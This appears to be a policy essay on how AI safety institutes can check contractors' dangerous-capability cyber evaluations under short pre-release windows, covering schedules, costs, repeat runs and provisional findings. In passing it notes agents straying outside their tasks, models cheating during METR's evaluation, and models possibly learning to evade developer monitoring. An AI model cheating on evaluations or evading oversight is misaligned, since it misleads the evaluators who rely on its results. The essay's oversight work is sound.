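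UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised that before resuming them it would tighten control of internet access, monitor runs as they happen, and reassess how it designs evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that the institute had made these changes and could resume most evaluation activity. So for about two months UK AISI could not have repeated a contractor's highest-risk cyber tests, even with access to the model.

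The changes also make older results harder to reproduce. Suppose a contractor let the model use the open internet, and the institute repeats the test with access only to a short list of approved sites. A lower score might just mean that the model could no longer download a tool it needed. The institute could ask the contractor to run some tasks under the new restrictions so that the test conditions match.

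Live monitoring creates a similar problem if it stops a run when the agent goes outside its task. The contractor and the institute need to agree beforehand whether a stopped run counts as a failure, and should report the number of stopped runs either way. UK AISI is also adding checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. These checks take time, but an institute can do them before it receives the model.

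### An illustrative schedule for ten working days

The schedule below is an illustration, not a description of how any institute works. It applies the checks to the hypothetical 200-task cyber test and rests on these assumptions:

- The model arrives on the first morning and doesn't change, and the contractor already has permission to use it with safeguards off.
- The contractor runs every task five times. Runs take two hours on average, and the developer allows 50 at once.
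- A run costs $10, as in the earlier elicitation example.
- An automated scan costs 50 cents per transcript for each question, and reviewers ask three questions.
- A person needs 10 minutes to review a task's code and 20 minutes to read a transcript.

| Check | Staff hours | Model cost | If the window is five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before access** | | | |
| Review the scaffold, scorer and all 200 tasks | 40 | None | Keep |
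| Dry run on an older model, with scans | 24 | $2,300 | Keep |
| Agree the re-run sample size, counting rules and rubric | 16 | None | Keep |
| **During the window** | | | |
| Connect the model and try a few tasks (day 1) | 10 | Under $100 | Keep |
| Check the logs as they arrive, and re-score (days 2–4) | 6 | None | Keep |
| Scan 1,000 transcripts and read 90 (days 2–6) | 30 | $1,500 | Read 45 |
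| Repeat 50 tasks five times each (days 4–5) | 12 | $2,500 | Keep |
| Short elicitation challenge (days 5–8) | 45 | $4,500 | Move to after release |
| Write up the findings (days 9–10) | 20 | None | Halve the time |
| **After release** | | | |
| Repeat all 200 tasks five times each | 20 | $10,000 | Keep |
| Five-day elicitation challenge | 75 | $7,000 | Keep |

The checks take 80 staff hours before the access window, 123 during it and 95 afterwards. The institute's model costs for those three periods are about $2,300, $8,500 and $17,000. The contractor's own 1,000 runs cost another $10,000.

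The dry run with an older model is useful because most faults in a test don't depend on the model. Reviewers can use it to find a missing program or an exposed secret string, and they can label its transcripts to check the LLM judge. It may not reveal a shortcut that only a stronger model would find, so people still have to read the new model's transcripts.

The institute and contractor agree in advance to re-run 50 tasks, but the institute draws them only after the contractor has delivered its logs. The re-run checks the contractor's result, though the two scores can differ by up to about nine points by chance. It also provides the baseline for the elicitation challenge, in which two people spend three days improving the set-up on other tasks and then run it on the same 50. These two must not see the logs for the 50 tasks before that run, so other staff have to read the transcripts.

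Halving the review window reduces the institute's work during it from 123 hours to 53. The repeat run still fits because it needs only ten hours of computing, which can run overnight. There is no longer time for the elicitation challenge, which can't start until the contractor has finished and then takes several days of skilled work. Reviewers can still use the contractor's logs to see whether the model was solving more tasks as it approached the step limit, but without a challenge the institute has little basis for claiming that the model cannot do something.

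With three working days, as UK AISI had for Opus 4.6, the contractor could run each task once in about eight hours. Reviewers could scan those 200 transcripts and read perhaps 20. They could also repeat 50 tasks once, but the two scores could differ by up to 20 points by chance alone, so the repeat would reveal only large errors. The institute's trust in the result would depend mostly on the checks it did before the model arrived.

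The cost estimate depends heavily on the price of a run. UK AISI has warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). At $100 a run, the checks during the ten-day window would cost about $71,500. UK AISI's open-source tool optstop could reduce this cost by stopping tests where estimates are precise or stable enough.

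Staff may be harder to find than money. An institute that reviewed four contracted tests in the same ten days would need nearly 500 hours of staff time, or almost seven people doing nothing else. The same people probably also run the institute's own tests.

### Finishing the review after release

An institute could do the urgent checks before release and the rest once the model is public. It would then have more time, contractors could use the model without special permission, and other researchers could try to reproduce the result. Re-scoring answers, reading transcripts and checking the logs against the gateway's records can be done just as well after release, because they concern runs that have already happened.

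Repeat runs and elicitation require access to the model itself, and the public version may not be the one the contractor tested. METR tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5, and UK AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a repeat run after release gives a different score, reviewers may not know whether the contractor made a mistake or the developer changed the model. An institute could ask the developer to keep the tested version available for, say, three months.

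Safeguards may also block the test. OpenAI says it can reserve GPT-5.6's most sensitive cyber and biological abilities for trusted defenders even when the models are broadly available. A contractor using a public account might then record refusals where it had earlier recorded successes. The institute would need special access again, so it would still depend on the developer after release.

The most serious objection to a late review is that the developer has already decided to release the model. How much this matters depends on what the developer can still change. A developer that hosts its model can add safeguards, restrict some users or withdraw the model, but one that has published the weights can't take back downloaded copies. A late correction can also help officials prepare for attacks, and it can improve the test before the next model arrives.

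Release can also happen in stages. According to thezvi's *GPT-5.6*, OpenAI rolled the model out over several weeks, at first only to users the White House had approved. OpenAI kept testing its safeguards during this preview. An institute could use such a period to finish its repeat runs before most people get access, but the developer would need to agree that a bad result could delay the next stage.

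Checks that would refine a figure can therefore reasonably finish after release, but it is much riskier to delay a check that could overturn the reason for releasing the model. If a developer relies on a contractor's finding that its model can't carry out a certain attack, the elicitation challenge should come before release, even if that means repeating fewer tasks.

### Provisional findings

When an institute has to report before it has finished checking, it can state what it has checked. METR did this for GPT-5.6 Sol. It listed the access it had received and gave three estimates of the model's time horizon, depending on how it counted cheating. The estimate that excluded cheating attempts was 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the estimates robust, but it still concluded that the model probably wasn't far beyond the state of the art, based partly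 on other benchmark scores OpenAI shared.

METR also disclosed that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, but said that OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions. It advised readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. These disclosures let readers judge the conditions of the evaluation as well as the measurement itself.

An institute could likewise match its wording about a contractor's result to the checks it had completed. No institute is known to use the following scale, which assumes the checks found no faults in the cyber test.

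| Checks completed | What the institute could write |
|---|---|
| Read the report | The contractor reports that the model solved 60% of the tasks. We have not checked this figure. |
| Checked and re-scored the logs, and read selected transcripts | The contractor's records support the figure of 60%. |
| Repeated part of the test | We also repeated 50 tasks, and our score was within the range expected from chance. |
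| Challenged the elicitation | Two of our staff spent three days trying to improve the set-up and found no clear gain. |

People may repeat the 60% and forget the sentence after it. An institute can reduce this risk by stating how much checking was done in the same sentence as the score, and by leaving out any claim its checks don't yet support. It should also give a date for the final result, since otherwise a provisional finding could remain the only one. Provisional findings take little work and don't require anyone's permission, so an institute can use them however long its review window is.

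### Longer windows and earlier access

Twenty working days would leave enough time before release for both of the checks that the schedule puts after it. The contractor would finish by the fourth day, the full repeat would need about 40 hours of computing, and a second team could have its five days. But more time doesn't make up for poor access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that evaluators who have 20 business days but can only send requests to the model and read its answers can provide no more than basic assurance.

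Developers have a commercial reason to resist longer review windows, because each extra week delays a product that competitors may soon match. UK AISI and its American counterpart can request more time but cannot require it. An institute might have more success if it asked for extra time only when the first results were surprising. UK AISI's 2024 tiers worked this way, with a concerning result in the quick automated tests triggering the slower ones.

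Access during development would give an institute more time without delaying the release. It would also suit the way risks are changing, as UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that they now emerge earlier, while developers are still building their systems. The institute isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers. METR considers it impossible to check in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation whether a model might learn to evade its developer's monitoring, because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

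An unfinished model would be most useful for checking contractors as a better dry run. The contractor could fix its tools and the second team could develop prompts and scaffolds on a model similar to the final one. The scores might not apply to the final version, because later training can change what the model does. The institute would still need to repeat some tasks on the final version, and the developer would have to trust more people with an unreleased model for longer.

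### Working alongside contractors

Institute staff could instead sit with the contractor during the test. They would see crashes as they happened, notice if someone dropped tasks, and settle questions about settings in minutes. In a three-day window, this might save more time than any other change. The contractor would also find it harder to leave out a whole evaluation.

The reviewers would lose some independence, however. Someone who helped choose the 100-step limit may be slow to question it later, and may share the contractor's misunderstanding of a task. The institute could have one person work alongside the contractor while others, who have not discussed the set-up with the contractor, read the transcripts and run the elicitation challenge.

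That arrangement needs more people. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that UK AISI must avoid overstretching its technical staff. An institute with few reviewers would do better to place someone with the contractor during the dry run, when there is time to fix the test, and keep its staff separate once the new model arrives.
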